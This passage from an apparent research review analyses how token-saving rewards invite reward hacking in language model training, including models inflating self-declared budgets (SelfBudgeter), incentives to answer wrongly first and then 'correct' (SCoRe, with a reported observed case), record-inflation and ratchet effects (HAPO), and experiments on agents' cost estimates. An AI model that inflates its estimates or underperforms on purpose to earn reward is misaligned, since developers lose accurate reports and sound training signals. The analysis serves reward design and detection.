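So the reward for a correct answer rises with the credited saving until that saving reaches $\alpha$. The length of the solution affects the reward only through the ratio $C/B$. A 500-token solution with a budget of 1,000 scores the same as a 5,000-token solution with a budget of 10,000, provided neither budget exceeds its cap.

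The table shows the scores for a solution of 1,000 tokens when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Declared budget | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 667 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 800 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1,250 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| 1,500 | 0.97 | −0.47 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 2,100 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A correct answer earns 0.75 if the model declared an accurate token budget and 1.00 if it declared twice that amount. Most of the gain comes from the first 50% of inflation, which already raises the reward to 0.97.

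When the model writes the budget, it doesn't yet know whether its answer will be correct. If it answers correctly with probability $p$, and the budget doesn't affect $p$ or $C$, its expected score is

$$p - 0.25 + 0.25\,(2p - 1)\,\sin\frac{\pi S}{2\alpha}$$

When $p$ is above one half, the best budget for the model to declare is $C/(1-\alpha)$, which is twice the solution's length at $\alpha = 0.5$. When $p$ is below one half, the best budget is $C/(1+\alpha)$, or two thirds of the length at the same $\alpha$. The reward therefore trains the model to overstate its budget on easy questions and understate it on hard ones.

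Li and colleagues adapted their reward from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which used a cosine-shaped length reward, without a declared budget, to train a model of 8 billion parameters. When training accuracy was low, the reward pushed more strongly towards long answers, and the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A penalty on repeated phrases reduced the repetition. A model that declares its own budget can more easily make a wrong answer long relative to that budget, by declaring a smaller one.

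### Shortening the solution is riskier than raising the number

Li and colleagues intended the model to raise its score by writing shorter solutions. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, cutting a correct solution from 1,000 tokens to 500 raises the score from 0.75 to 1.00, the same gain as doubling the budget. But a shorter solution might be wrong, and a wrong answer at 500 tokens scores −0.50. If the model is always right at 1,000 tokens, cutting to 500 raises its average score only if it is still right more than five times in six. The model avoids that risk by writing a larger budget, as long as doing so doesn't change the solution.

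In practice the budget does change the solution somewhat. Li and colleagues took a model trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ and filled in the budget themselves, with values from 50 to 2,000 tokens. Average solution length rose roughly linearly with the budget, with a moderate slope, and started higher for harder problems.

On a line like that, solution length grows more slowly than the budget. Suppose a solution takes 300 tokens plus half the declared budget. With a budget of 1,000, the model uses 800 tokens and is credited with a 20% saving. With a budget of 2,000, it uses 1,300 tokens and is credited with a 35% saving. Inflating the budget therefore improves the model's score while wasting 500 tokens.

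Random variation in solution length limits how far the model can usefully inflate its budget, because the score drops sharply at the edge of the range. In the table, raising the budget from 2,000 to 2,100 halves the score of a correct answer. If the model always gets a question right, in 800, 1,000 or 1,200 tokens with equal probability, its best budget at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 1,600. That is 60% above the average length and scores 0.97 on average. A budget of 2,000 would score only 0.83, because the 800-token solutions would fall outside the range.

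Another measurement fits the derivation. For the model trained with $\alpha = 0.2$, the formula favours solutions at 0.8 times the budget on questions the model usually gets right. The model got 76% of GSM8K questions right. Li and colleagues fitted a line to its solution lengths on that test, and the slope was 0.793 tokens of solution per token of budget. On a sample of MATH problems, where accuracy was lower and understating would be advantageous more often, the slope was 1.025.

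This is suggestive at best, because the slope of a fitted line differs from the average ratio of length to budget, and imprecise budgets would also flatten the line even if the model set them honestly.

### Why the cap did not prevent it

The penalty for exceeding the cap is 0.4, while inflation gains at most 0.25, so inflating past the cap is always a net loss. But the cap stays at the length of the untrained model's answer while training makes the solutions shorter. In one of the preprint's runs with $\alpha = 0.5$, average length fell from 1,738 tokens to 719 on GSM8K and from 3,731 to 1,023 on MATH. If answers to the training questions shortened as much as they did on these test questions, the model could typically double its declarations and still stay under the cap.

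This may also explain the timing. At first, the solutions are about as long as the cap allows, so the model has little room to inflate and gains more by learning to land inside the permitted range. It can inflate without penalty only after the solutions have shrunk. The cap is loose because it comes from a frozen model that used more tokens than it needed.

There is no cap for questions that the untrained model got wrong. The trained model also fails on many of these, and understating the budget then earns more reward. The design leaves a gap for questions that the model learns to solve during training. Once the model gets such a question right more than half the time, only the tolerance limits how far it can increase its reward by inflating the budget.

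### The remedy

Li and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that falls steadily during training:

$$\alpha_{\text{now}} = 6.0 - 5.9 \cdot \frac{\text{current step}}{\text{total steps}}$$

A tight, fixed tolerance had caused a different problem, in which the budget quickly collapsed to the length of the solution before the model had learned to budget well. The falling tolerance is meant to give the model freedom early on and then force the budget and the solution's length closer together.

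The formula suggests that this leaves the incentive in place for most of training, because the tolerance $\alpha$ stays above 1 for the first 85% of it. When $\alpha$ is above 1, no solution is too short for its budget, since it cannot fall short by more than 100%. On a question that the model usually gets right, a larger budget then always scores higher, up to the cap.

The possible gain is small at first. At $\alpha = 6$, even an enormous budget would raise a correct answer's score only from 0.75 to 0.81. The score could reach about 0.88 at $\alpha = 3$ and 1.00 at $\alpha = 1$. But when all five answers are correct, GRPO's rescaling can turn even small score differences into full-strength updates.

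By the end, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the best budget is $C/0.9$, about 11% above the length of the solution. The gain from perfect padding is still 0.25, but the amount of padding that raises the score has shrunk. Hitting the target is also harder, because an answer more than 10% away from its budget gets the minimum score. In the test with $\alpha = 0.2$, only 65% of solutions came within 20% of their budgets.

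Li and colleagues compared three schedules for the tolerance on the small model. The third test, AIME 2025, is a difficult mathematics competition.

| Tolerance | GSM8K: accuracy, tokens | MATH500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 79.9%, 709 | 73.1%, 1,016 | 10.0%, 1,545 |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 83.2%, 1,149 | 75.9%, 1,769 | 17.8%, 2,366 |
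| Falling in a straight line | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |

The straight-line schedule gave the most accurate model and the longest answers. The comparison doesn't show whether the schedule stopped the inflation, because the fixed tolerance it was compared with was 0.2, and the inflation appeared at 0.5. The results also cover accuracy and solution length but not the declared budgets. Plotting declared budget against solution length under the falling tolerance, as the paper does for 0.5, would test this directly.

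The derivation doesn't explain why the run with the tight tolerance produced by far the shortest answers. With a cap in place, a correct answer can earn full marks once the solution is down to $(1-\alpha)$ times the cap. At $\alpha = 0.2$, that is 80% of the untrained length, so a tight tolerance should give little reason to shorten further. Perhaps short solutions vary less in length, which would make it easier to land within 20% of the budget, but no experiment in the paper isolates this effect.

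### How much the model really saved

Li and colleagues report that the small model's answers became 61% shorter on average across the three tests. They also trained versions with parts of the reward removed, which helps show how much of that saving came from the budget.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy, tokens | MATH500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.1%, 2,865 | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
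| Format and correctness only | 84.6%, 1,258 | 76.3%, 3,123 | 20.0%, 11,095 |
| With the comparison of budget and length, without the cap penalty | 82.9%, 2,151 | 78.0%, 3,109 | 15.6%, 4,672 |
| With the cap penalty, without the comparison | 84.3%, 1,263 | 76.7%, 2,983 | 21.1%, 7,263 |
| Full reward | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |

The second row shows how long the answers become when training doesn't reward any saving, so it is close to a held-out estimate. Compared with that row, the full reward shortened answers by 2% on GSM8K, 25% on MATH500 and 61% on AIME 2025. Compared with the untrained model, it shortened them by 57%, 56% and 70%. So on GSM8K, nearly all of the saving would have happened without any reward for it. Nobody raised the reference, so the difference isn't a manufactured saving, but a developer who rewarded savings relative to the untrained model would mostly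 be rewarding shortening that would have happened anyway.

Without a cap (third row), answers on GSM8K averaged 2,151 tokens, 75% more than with the full reward and 71% more than with no budget reward. This is expected if larger budgets also lead to longer solutions, because the score depends only on the ratio of length to budget. The ablation gives no figures for the declared budgets, so it cannot confirm that they rose. On AIME 2025, the length-to-budget score shortened answers a great deal even without the cap. Accuracy there is a rough measure, since the competition has 30 questions and each figure averages three runs. The drop from 21.1% to 15.6% amounts to five answers out of 90.

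The savings didn't reduce quality on the easier tests. Li and colleagues looked at GSM8K answers that had shrunk by more than 30%. In 173 cases only the trained model was right, and in 20 only the untrained model was. Where both were right, 96% of the reductions came from dropping conversational filler and only 4% from a more efficient solution.

The 7-billion-parameter model improved too. Its answers became 48% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.3% on GSM8K while barely changing on MATH500. On two tests outside mathematics, the small model's answers were less than half as long as before, and its accuracy was slightly lower on one and higher on the other. Training that rewards inflation can evidently still produce a useful model, so a developer who checks only accuracy and length could easily miss the inflation.

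### Budgets that earn nothing when the model beats them

Other methods also have the model declare its effort in advance, but do not reward it for using less than it declared. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave a model three problems at once and a shared limit of 1,024 tokens. Before each problem, the model either skips it or declares whether it expects to use fewer than 256 tokens, between 256 and 512, or more than 512. It earns one point only if the answer is correct and its token use falls in the declared range, so it gains nothing by declaring a high range and then writing a short solution.

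Like a penalty on the gap between declared and actual use, this rule alone doesn't discourage waste. A correct 240-token solution declared at the middle level scores nothing, but padding it with 20 more tokens would earn the point. The shared limit discourages padding because tokens wasted on one problem are not available for the next, and two solutions of more than 512 tokens each would exceed the limit.

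Zhao and colleagues also use a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their spread within the group, so it doesn't magnify small differences in reward. To test whether the declarations help, they trained a version without them, rewarded only for correctness. On sets of three problems in mixed order, that version scored 1.21 points out of 3 under the limit used in training, against 1.13 for the full method. When they halved the limit to 512 tokens, the full method did better, scoring 0.97 against 0.80. The declarations seem to help the model ration its effort when tokens are scarce, even though it gets no reward for using fewer tokens than it declared.

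In *Think in Blocks* (Zhu, Chen and Mao, 2025), the model declares how many blocks of reasoning it will write. The reward subtracts penalties for each declared block, for the average block length, and for any difference between the declared and actual number of blocks. Declaring an extra block without writing it therefore increases both the first and third penalties. All the penalties shrink when accuracy is low and can reach zero, at which point inflating the declaration doesn't change the reward.

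A block has no fixed size, so the model can also distort the count by changing how it divides its reasoning. Suppose it writes $T$ tokens of reasoning in $n$ blocks, with a charge of $a$ per block and $c$ per token of average block length. The total charge is $an + cT/n$, which is lowest at $n = \sqrt{cT/a}$. This count depends on the charges the developer chose, not on how many steps the reasoning has. A model would therefore find it harder to gain reward by inflating a declared block count than by inflating SelfBudgeter's budget, but the block count may be a worse measure of the cost.

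A model can also be trained to give shorter answers without basing the reward on a comparison with its own forecast. *LAPO* (2025) first measures the length of a model's successful solutions, then trains the model to reason at suitable lengths. Because the target comes from what the model actually wrote, the model cannot raise it just by stating a larger number, though longer successful solutions could still raise it.

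## Training on improvement over one's own earlier attempt or record

SelfBudgeter's model raised the budget it was judged against by writing a larger number. Other training methods compare a model with its own earlier performance, so it can make the comparison easier only by doing worse work first.

Two published methods train a model on improvement over its own earlier answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced SCoRe, which adds a reward bonus when a second attempt at a problem improves on the first. *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, Cornell University, 2025) compared the length of each new answer with that of the model's shortest correct answer so far to the same problem.

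Neither set of results shows a model that learned to do worse first, but both teams published their figures for other reasons and weren't testing for this. The better explanations for the result are how SCoRe assigned credit and which reference HAPO used. A small bonus can't explain it, because SCoRe's was ten times its ordinary reward.

### SCoRe's bonus

Kumar and colleagues wanted a model to fix its own mistakes without outside help. The model answers a problem, then gets an instruction saying there might be an error and asking it to correct any. The instruction is the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

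Without training to improve on its first attempt, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

Rewarding a correct second answer didn't fix this. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model that gives its best answer first and repeats it can get as much reward as one that corrects itself.

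Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

$$a\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a$ is 10. On the second attempt, repairing a wrong answer earns 11, repeating a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 10.

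A model that knew the answer could exploit a reward for improvement by writing a wrong answer first and then "correcting" it. Similarly, an agent rewarded for cutting costs could inflate them in a baseline month. The model can also tell the two attempts apart, because the instruction to look for an error comes only before the second.

### How far back the credit reaches

Whether training teaches this trick depends on how much of the second attempt's reward it credits to the first. Let $d$ be the discount factor, as before, now applied to a reward that comes one attempt later. Training then credits the first attempt with

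$$r_1 + d\,\big[r_2 + a(r_2 - r_1)\big] = (1 - da)\,r_1 + d(1 + a)\,r_2$$

The factor $1 - da$ is the value of a correct first answer if the second answer stays the same. With $a = 10$ and $d = 0.8$, it is −7, so a correct first answer lowers the model's reward. With $a = 1$ and the same discount, it is 0.2, so a correct first answer still raises the reward slightly. With $d = 0$, it is 1, however large the bonus.

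The table gives the credit for the first attempt in each case.

| First answer | Second answer | $a=10$, $d=0$ | $a=10$, $d=0.8$ | $a=1$, $d=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Failing on purpose is risky because the model might not recover. In the middle column, a model that would otherwise be right on both attempts gains from failing the first only if it then corrects itself more than about one time in five. The untrained Gemini corrected only about a tenth of its wrong answers, but those were genuine mistakes, and a deliberate mistake should be easier to correct.

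Training could start discouraging correct first answers right away, before the model has learned to fake corrections. At the untrained model's success rates, with $a = 10$ and $d = 0.8$, a correct first answer would get an average credit of −0.84, because the model so often changes it to a wrong one, and a wrong first answer would get +0.85. This calculation is rough, since it pools easy and hard problems, while training compares answers to the same problem.

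Kumar and colleagues avoided this by crediting each attempt in their experiments only for its own reward, as they explain in an appendix. This is the same as setting $d$ to 0, so the first attempt got nothing from the bonus.

With that setting, the bonus also stops comparing the two answers. The first answer is already fixed when the second begins, so the term $-a r_1$ drops out of the average update, as does any reference that the model's current output can't change. The average update is then the same as if a correct second answer earned a reward of 11 instead of 1. This follows from the formula, but the paper presents the bonus as a reward for progress.

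The same appendix covers a test with $d = 0.8$ and $a = 1$. The model again gave its best answer first and did not change it. This behaviour earns more reward under these settings, with 1.8 for being right twice and 1.6 for a repair (last column of the table). The paper reports no run with $a = 10$ and $d$ above zero, where failing first would earn more. Such a run would directly test whether the model learns to fail first, and would require only one extra measurement, first-attempt accuracy.

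A developer could end up with this setting by accident, because simple versions of group-relative training credit every token with the episode's total, which amounts to $d = 1$. With SCoRe's bonus, a correct first answer would then contribute −9 to that total.

One repair would be to add $a r_1$ to the first attempt's reward. The factor on $r_1$ becomes $1 + a(1-d)$, which is positive for any discount factor $d$ from 0 to 1. Potential-based shaping works the same way, whereas SCoRe's bonus penalizes the model for leaving a good state without rewarding it for getting there. However, the repair might bring back the problem that the bonus was meant to solve, because it would give the model even more incentive to perfect its first answer and then stop.

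### First attempts improved

First attempts on MATH improved during training. Kumar and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed, which helps isolate the effect of the bonus.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% |

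First-attempt accuracy was the same with and without the bonus, so the bonus did no visible harm there. Credit assignment more likely protected first attempts than the first stage of training, which held them close to the original model. Without that stage, they still reached 59.2%, only four problems fewer out of 500. Training on single attempts gave the best first answers, but SCoRe fell short of it by the same amount with or without the bonus.

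The programming results are less reassuring. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. First-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. A model that was holding back on its first attempt would produce the same pattern. But the drop is only two problems out of 164, and training did not reward the model for failing first. A programming run without the bonus would help show whether the model was holding back, but the paper only includes that comparison for mathematics.

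### A reimplementation, and a report of the exploit

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) of Microsoft Research reimplemented SCoRe to compare it with their own method, which trains models to deal with counterarguments. They kept $a = 10$ and measured first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Untrained | Trained for accuracy alone | SCoRe |
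|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 54.1% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 27.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |

Neither model's first answers became less accurate than they were before training. Abbasloo and Cheng describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns". That probably means each attempt gets credit only for its own reward, as in the original. It could also mean that the first attempt gets full credit for the second attempt's reward as well, which would put a weight of −9 on a correct first answer. This second reading is unlikely, because Qwen's first answers improved more than they did with training for accuracy alone.

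Gemma's result is harder to interpret because it ended four points below the model trained for accuracy alone. Ordinary factors could explain this gap, including the large variation between the three SCoRe runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. About 5% of the first answers during training were also in an unusable format, and nothing rewarded the first answer during the first half of training.

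The same paper directly but very briefly reports a model doing worse on its first attempt. In Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, the model answers a question, argues against its answer and then gives a final answer. Training credits the first answer with the reward for the whole exchange. Since the reward favours correcting a flawed first answer, the model could degrade that answer so there is always something to correct. Abbasloo and Cheng write that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase". They don't give the reward settings that produced it or say how far accuracy fell, so their report shows that the behaviour can occur but not how readily.

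Under the published reward, a model gains nothing by getting its first answer wrong. Leaving aside a smaller reward for judging the counterargument correctly, a model that is right both times receives 1 for each answer, or 2 in total. If its first answer and the counterargument are both wrong, a correct final answer receives double, also 2. Failing first therefore gives the same total at best, and the model risks not finding the right answer later.

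One tested variant of the reward gives a model more for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. It halves the reward for the first answer and adds 0.3 for a correction the model makes itself, so a correction earns 2.3 and being right twice earns 1.5. After 150 training steps, first-answer accuracy was 70.6% with this variant and 70.9% with the published reward, a difference of one question out of 327. These results come from a single run of each.

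The likely reason is that the model could hardly ever earn the larger reward. When its first answer and the counterargument were both wrong, the untrained Qwen3-8B then found the right answer only 3.5% of the time. Training can only strengthen what the model does, so the model may not learn within 150 steps a trick that would raise its reward but almost never succeeds. A stronger model or a longer run could give a different result.

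Some developers already design rewards with first attempts in mind. In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) train models to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. The model starts with single attempts and later gets several turns, with feedback from running its code. The researchers anchor the reward for these longer exchanges on the first turn, aiming to limit reward hacking across turns without making first attempts worse. This gives the model a reason to get the program right on the first try, even when it knows it can try again. The anchor is a precaution, and its use doesn't show that a model had been failing on purpose.

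### HAPO's record of the shortest answer

Unlike SCoRe, HAPO takes its reference from earlier episodes. Huang and colleagues trained small models with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems over five passes, and stored the length of the shortest correct answer so far to each problem.

With $B$ as this record and $C$ as the length of a new answer, the length reward starts from

$$f = \cos\left(\min\left(\frac{\pi C}{2B},\ \pi\right)\right)$$

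This is close to 1 for a very short answer, 0 for one as long as the record, and −1 for one at least twice as long. A correct answer earns $1 + f$, with $f$ cut off at −0.7, so it gets at least 0.3. A wrong answer earns nothing if it is shorter than the record and a negative score if it is longer. Until the model has solved a problem once, there is no record and length doesn't affect the score.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that attempts the same problem three times. Its first answer is correct and uses 500 tokens, which earns 1 and sets the record. Its second uses 400 tokens but is wrong, so it earns 0 and the record doesn't change. Its third is correct and uses 167 tokens, which earns a length reward of 0.87, for a total of 1.87, and sets a new record. If the model then repeated its 500-token answer, it would earn only 0.3.

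They trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters and averaged the results over three mathematics tests.

| Model | Untrained: accuracy, tokens | Length reward off | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 64.1%, 7,710 | 66.0%, 5,674 | 62.2%, 3,937 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 70.8%, 4,764 | 71.6%, 4,355 | 66.3%, 3,205 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Inst | 42.5%, 1,681 | 43.5%, 844 | 41.0%, 694 |

DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's answers became 49% shorter, but as with SelfBudgeter, they also became much shorter when training rewarded only correctness. If the correctness-only run is used as a held-out estimate, the length reward shortened answers by 31% and lowered accuracy by almost four points. For the Qwen model, about 85% of the reduction would have happened without the length reward.

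The models show no sign of having padded their early answers. On the training problems, the average length and the average record both fell steadily during training. Huang and colleagues say the two reinforce each other, because shorter answers lower the record, which then favors still shorter answers.

Huang and colleagues also cut the weight of the length reward to a tenth. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's average response length barely changed, at 3,934 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 59.0%. They suspect that GRPO's rescaling of rewards cancels out part of the change in weight. If so, developers can't rely on giving a reward for savings a small weight to limit gaming.

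### Why a minimum is hard to inflate

HAPO's record can't go up. After each encounter, the new record is the smallest of the old record and the lengths of the new correct answers, so a long answer never changes it. An agent that wastes tokens therefore lowers its current reward without raising its later ones.

The model can still affect where the record starts. The first time it solves a problem, the shortest correct answer in the group sets the record. To make the record start high, the model would have to make all of its correct answers in that group long, since a single short one would set a low record.

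HAPO updates the record by taking the minimum of the old record and the new lengths. Huang and colleagues mention that a mean or a median could replace the minimum, and either of these can rise. If the record is 500 tokens and the model then gives four correct answers of 5,000 tokens each, the minimum stays at 500, but a mean or median would increase.

| Rule | New record | Length reward for a 500-token answer next time |
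|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 500 | 0 |
| Mean | 4,100 | 0.98 |
| Median | 5,000 | 0.99 |

Because of the cut-off, each 5,000-token answer loses only 0.7, no more than a correct answer of 750 tokens would lose. When the record is a mean, the inflated record fades slowly. If the model went back to 500 tokens, its next four encounters would bring length rewards of about 0.98, 0.80, 0.34 and 0.09, or 2.2 in total. An agent that counted these later rewards would end up with a much higher total reward.

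HAPO wouldn't train a model to inflate its record even if the record were a mean instead of a minimum, because it scores each encounter separately. If training did link encounters, or if the model planned ahead, using a minimum would still remove the gain from inflating an existing record.

Using the shortest correct answer as the reference also has a drawback, because one lucky guess can set it. If the model once guesses correctly in 50 tokens, every correct answer longer than about 75 tokens scores the same 0.3 from then on, whether it takes 100 tokens or 1,000. A median would be less sensitive to a lucky guess but more sensitive to padding.

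### Holding improvements back

A record that only falls also looks like a textbook case of the ratchet effect. Suppose a model could cut its answer from 500 tokens to 167 immediately. If it did, it would earn a length reward of 0.87 once, then nothing for repeating the same answer in the next two encounters. If it instead cut the answer by the same proportion each time, to 347, then 241, then 167 tokens, it would earn 0.46 each time, or 1.39 in total. A model that planned ahead would therefore shorten its answers gradually.

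HAPO's training gives the model no reason to do this. Within one encounter, GRPO compares all the sampled answers with the same record, so a correct answer of 167 tokens scores 0.87 for length and one of 347 tokens scores 0.46. Training therefore reinforces the shorter answer, with no penalty for the lower record that follows. If a developer combined the three encounters into one episode and summed their rewards, the slower model would earn more.

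## How current agents estimate costs, and a case of an altered baseline

SelfBudgeter's model learned to overstate its budgets during training. A developer who wants to spot the same change in another agent needs to know how accurate its estimates were before any reward depended on them. Experiments mostly find that agents underestimate token use, though models tend to overestimate how long a person would need for a task.

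### Estimates on recorded runs

Lin and colleagues let each of five models work through a set of tasks and recorded every step and its cost. They then showed each model part of its own recorded run and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a lower and an upper bound, or say that the task had become impossible. The run was already over, so the question added nothing to its cost, and the model couldn't lengthen or shorten the work to fit its answer.

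Three of the four environments measured tokens: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Search-R1, where the agent answers questions by searching documents; and SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. The fourth was the warehouse simulation. The models gained nothing from estimating high or low.

The bias towards low estimates was present at every stage of the runs. A few very expensive runs don't easily explain it, because they would pull the average above the cost of most runs, and a model that always guessed the average would then be too high more often than too low. Within an environment, the weaker models were more optimistic.

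The estimates were also imprecise. The table shows how often the model's interval contained the true remaining cost in successful runs. The figure in brackets is the share of tasks the model completed, which doesn't apply to the warehouse.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% (72%) | 23% (76%) | 46% (56%) | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% (69%) | 37% (71%) | 45% (52%) | 17% |
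| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% (69%) | 21% (54%) | 9% (39%) | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% (58%) | 21% (68%) | 36% (35%) | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% (33%) | 0% (35%) | 11% (7%) | 17% |

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation. In one place they say this figure is for the intervals, and in another they say it is for predicting whether the task is still feasible. Recalculating from their published results for the three environments with a success rate gives about 0.44 for the intervals. Without Qwen3-235B, which did poorly at both the tasks and the estimates, the correlation is roughly zero, so among the stronger models, task success is a weak predictor of how well a model will estimate its cost.

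Lin and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on worked examples from Sokoban and then with reinforcement learning, which raised the share of its intervals that contained the true cost from 10.5% to 47%. The same procedure reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for warehouse costs, but two other small models still got 0% on Sokoban. Widening the intervals is an easy way to raise this share. Very wide intervals contained the true cost more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%.

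Their score for an interval from $L$ to $U$ takes this into account. If the interval contains the true remaining cost $C$, it earns

$$1 - \frac{U - L}{C}$$

or zero if the interval is wider than $C$. An interval that misses also earns zero. Raising the upper bound therefore lowers the score unless the interval would otherwise have missed, whereas a reward for beating the estimate always favors a higher number. Rewarding accuracy didn't rule out gaming, however. When Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning without the worked examples, the model either declared every task impossible or exploited the reward with answers in an invalid format.

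Models' estimates are too low partly because they don't anticipate failure. In runs that eventually failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run once the model called the task impossible, which requires no reference figure, would have produced a real saving of 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

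### Estimates before a coding task

Bai and colleagues asked the agent for one estimate in advance, as a developer would if they planned to use it as a budget. The agent could use its tools to look around the code before answering, and it predicted its input and output tokens separately.

Input was the most expensive part of the bill, and the models generally predicted it less accurately than output because it depends on the files the agent will open. Bai and colleagues still think such estimates could provide a rough warning before an expensive run.

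People can't reliably check an agent's estimate by how hard the task looks. Human experts had rated the software problems in this experiment by how long a professional developer would need to solve them. These ratings correlated only modestly with token use (rank correlation 0.32). About 11% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

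An estimate that is reasonable for one model would be inflated for another. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 problems that every model solved, so it doesn't come from some models continuing to work on harder problems. To judge whether an estimate is too high, a developer has to compare it with the same model's costs.

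The way people write a task also affects its cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that careful task specification can substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks, and uses a cheap probe to predict what a new task will cost. If a team starts writing clearer instructions, its agents' work will cost less than their old estimates, even if the agents didn't inflate those estimates or become more efficient.

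### Telling an agent its budget

Agents might also use up whatever allowance they have, as departments sometimes do near the end of a financial year. An experiment by Nabi and colleagues comes close to testing this, because it separates enforcing a budget from telling the agent about it. In some runs the agent read a sentence stating its token budget, and in others it read a placebo sentence of similar length, which said only that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. The placebo was used to check whether adding any sentence changes the result.

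Their main comparison used 136 repair tasks with four runs each, so every row below covers 544 runs. The budget was 1,532 tokens.

| Cap enforced? | Sentence added | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Under the cap, the repair rate was 2.8 percentage points lower for agents that knew their budget than for those that read the placebo sentence (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). A running count of the remaining tokens didn't help either. The placebo raised the repair rate by 7.2 points compared with no added sentence. Nabi and colleagues think any extra sentence may shift the model's behavior, but they tried only one placebo, and its mention of evaluations could have affected the result.

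When nobody enforced the budget, agents that knew about it still used six times the budget on average. They used 8% less than agents that hadn't been told about it, but this difference is hard to interpret. Fifteen fewer of their runs reached the hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and if each of those had ended about 29,000 tokens sooner, that would account for the whole difference. The experiment also had no uncapped placebo condition, so an added sentence that didn't mention a budget might have had the same effect.

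The capped runs are better evidence of whether agents use up an allowance. Agents used about 40% of the budget on average, and telling them the budget raised use by only seven tokens compared with the placebo. Roughly 58% of the runs where agents were told the budget ended before reaching the cap.

This is weak evidence that agents won't pad their spending when they have a reason to. The instructions gave the agents no reason to think that low spending would shrink a later budget, or that they would gain by leaving tokens unused. Replies were also capped at 512 tokens, which left little room for waste. The placebo result matters for tests of padding that tell half of the agents about a future savings reward. The other half should read an unrelated sentence, or the experimenter may mistake the effect of extra text for a response to the incentive.

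### When a high estimate is a warning sign

Consistent overestimates after training on a savings reward are a warning sign, but an increase in estimates alone is not. If an agent used to estimate half the true cost and now estimates it correctly, its estimates have doubled and become more useful.

An agent can also honestly estimate more tokens than a task uses on average. Suppose a task is equally likely to use any number of tokens from 700 to 1,400. The average is 1,050, but an agent that wants to stay within its budget nine times out of ten has to declare 1,330, which is 27% more. If the developer rewards savings against that budget, the agent gets credit for saving 21% on average without changing how it works. The developer is then rewarding savings that didn't happen, just as if the agent had deliberately inflated its estimate by the same amount.

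Two checks help show whether caution explains the margin. If the agent aims to stay within budget in nine runs out of ten, about one run in ten should exceed it. If almost none do over several hundred runs, the agent is declaring more than that level of caution requires. The margin should also be wider on tasks with unpredictable costs than on routine ones. An agent that adds 50% to everything is probably not responding to uncertainty. An agent can fail both checks because it estimates badly, so neither establishes a motive.

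No published experiment seems to have offered existing language models a reward for coming in below a budget they set or a price they quote. Lin and colleagues offered no such reward, and Nabi and colleagues chose the budgets themselves. SelfBudgeter rewarded a model for beating its own figure, but it did so over hundreds of training steps, so its results don't show what a model would do when it first reads about the incentive.

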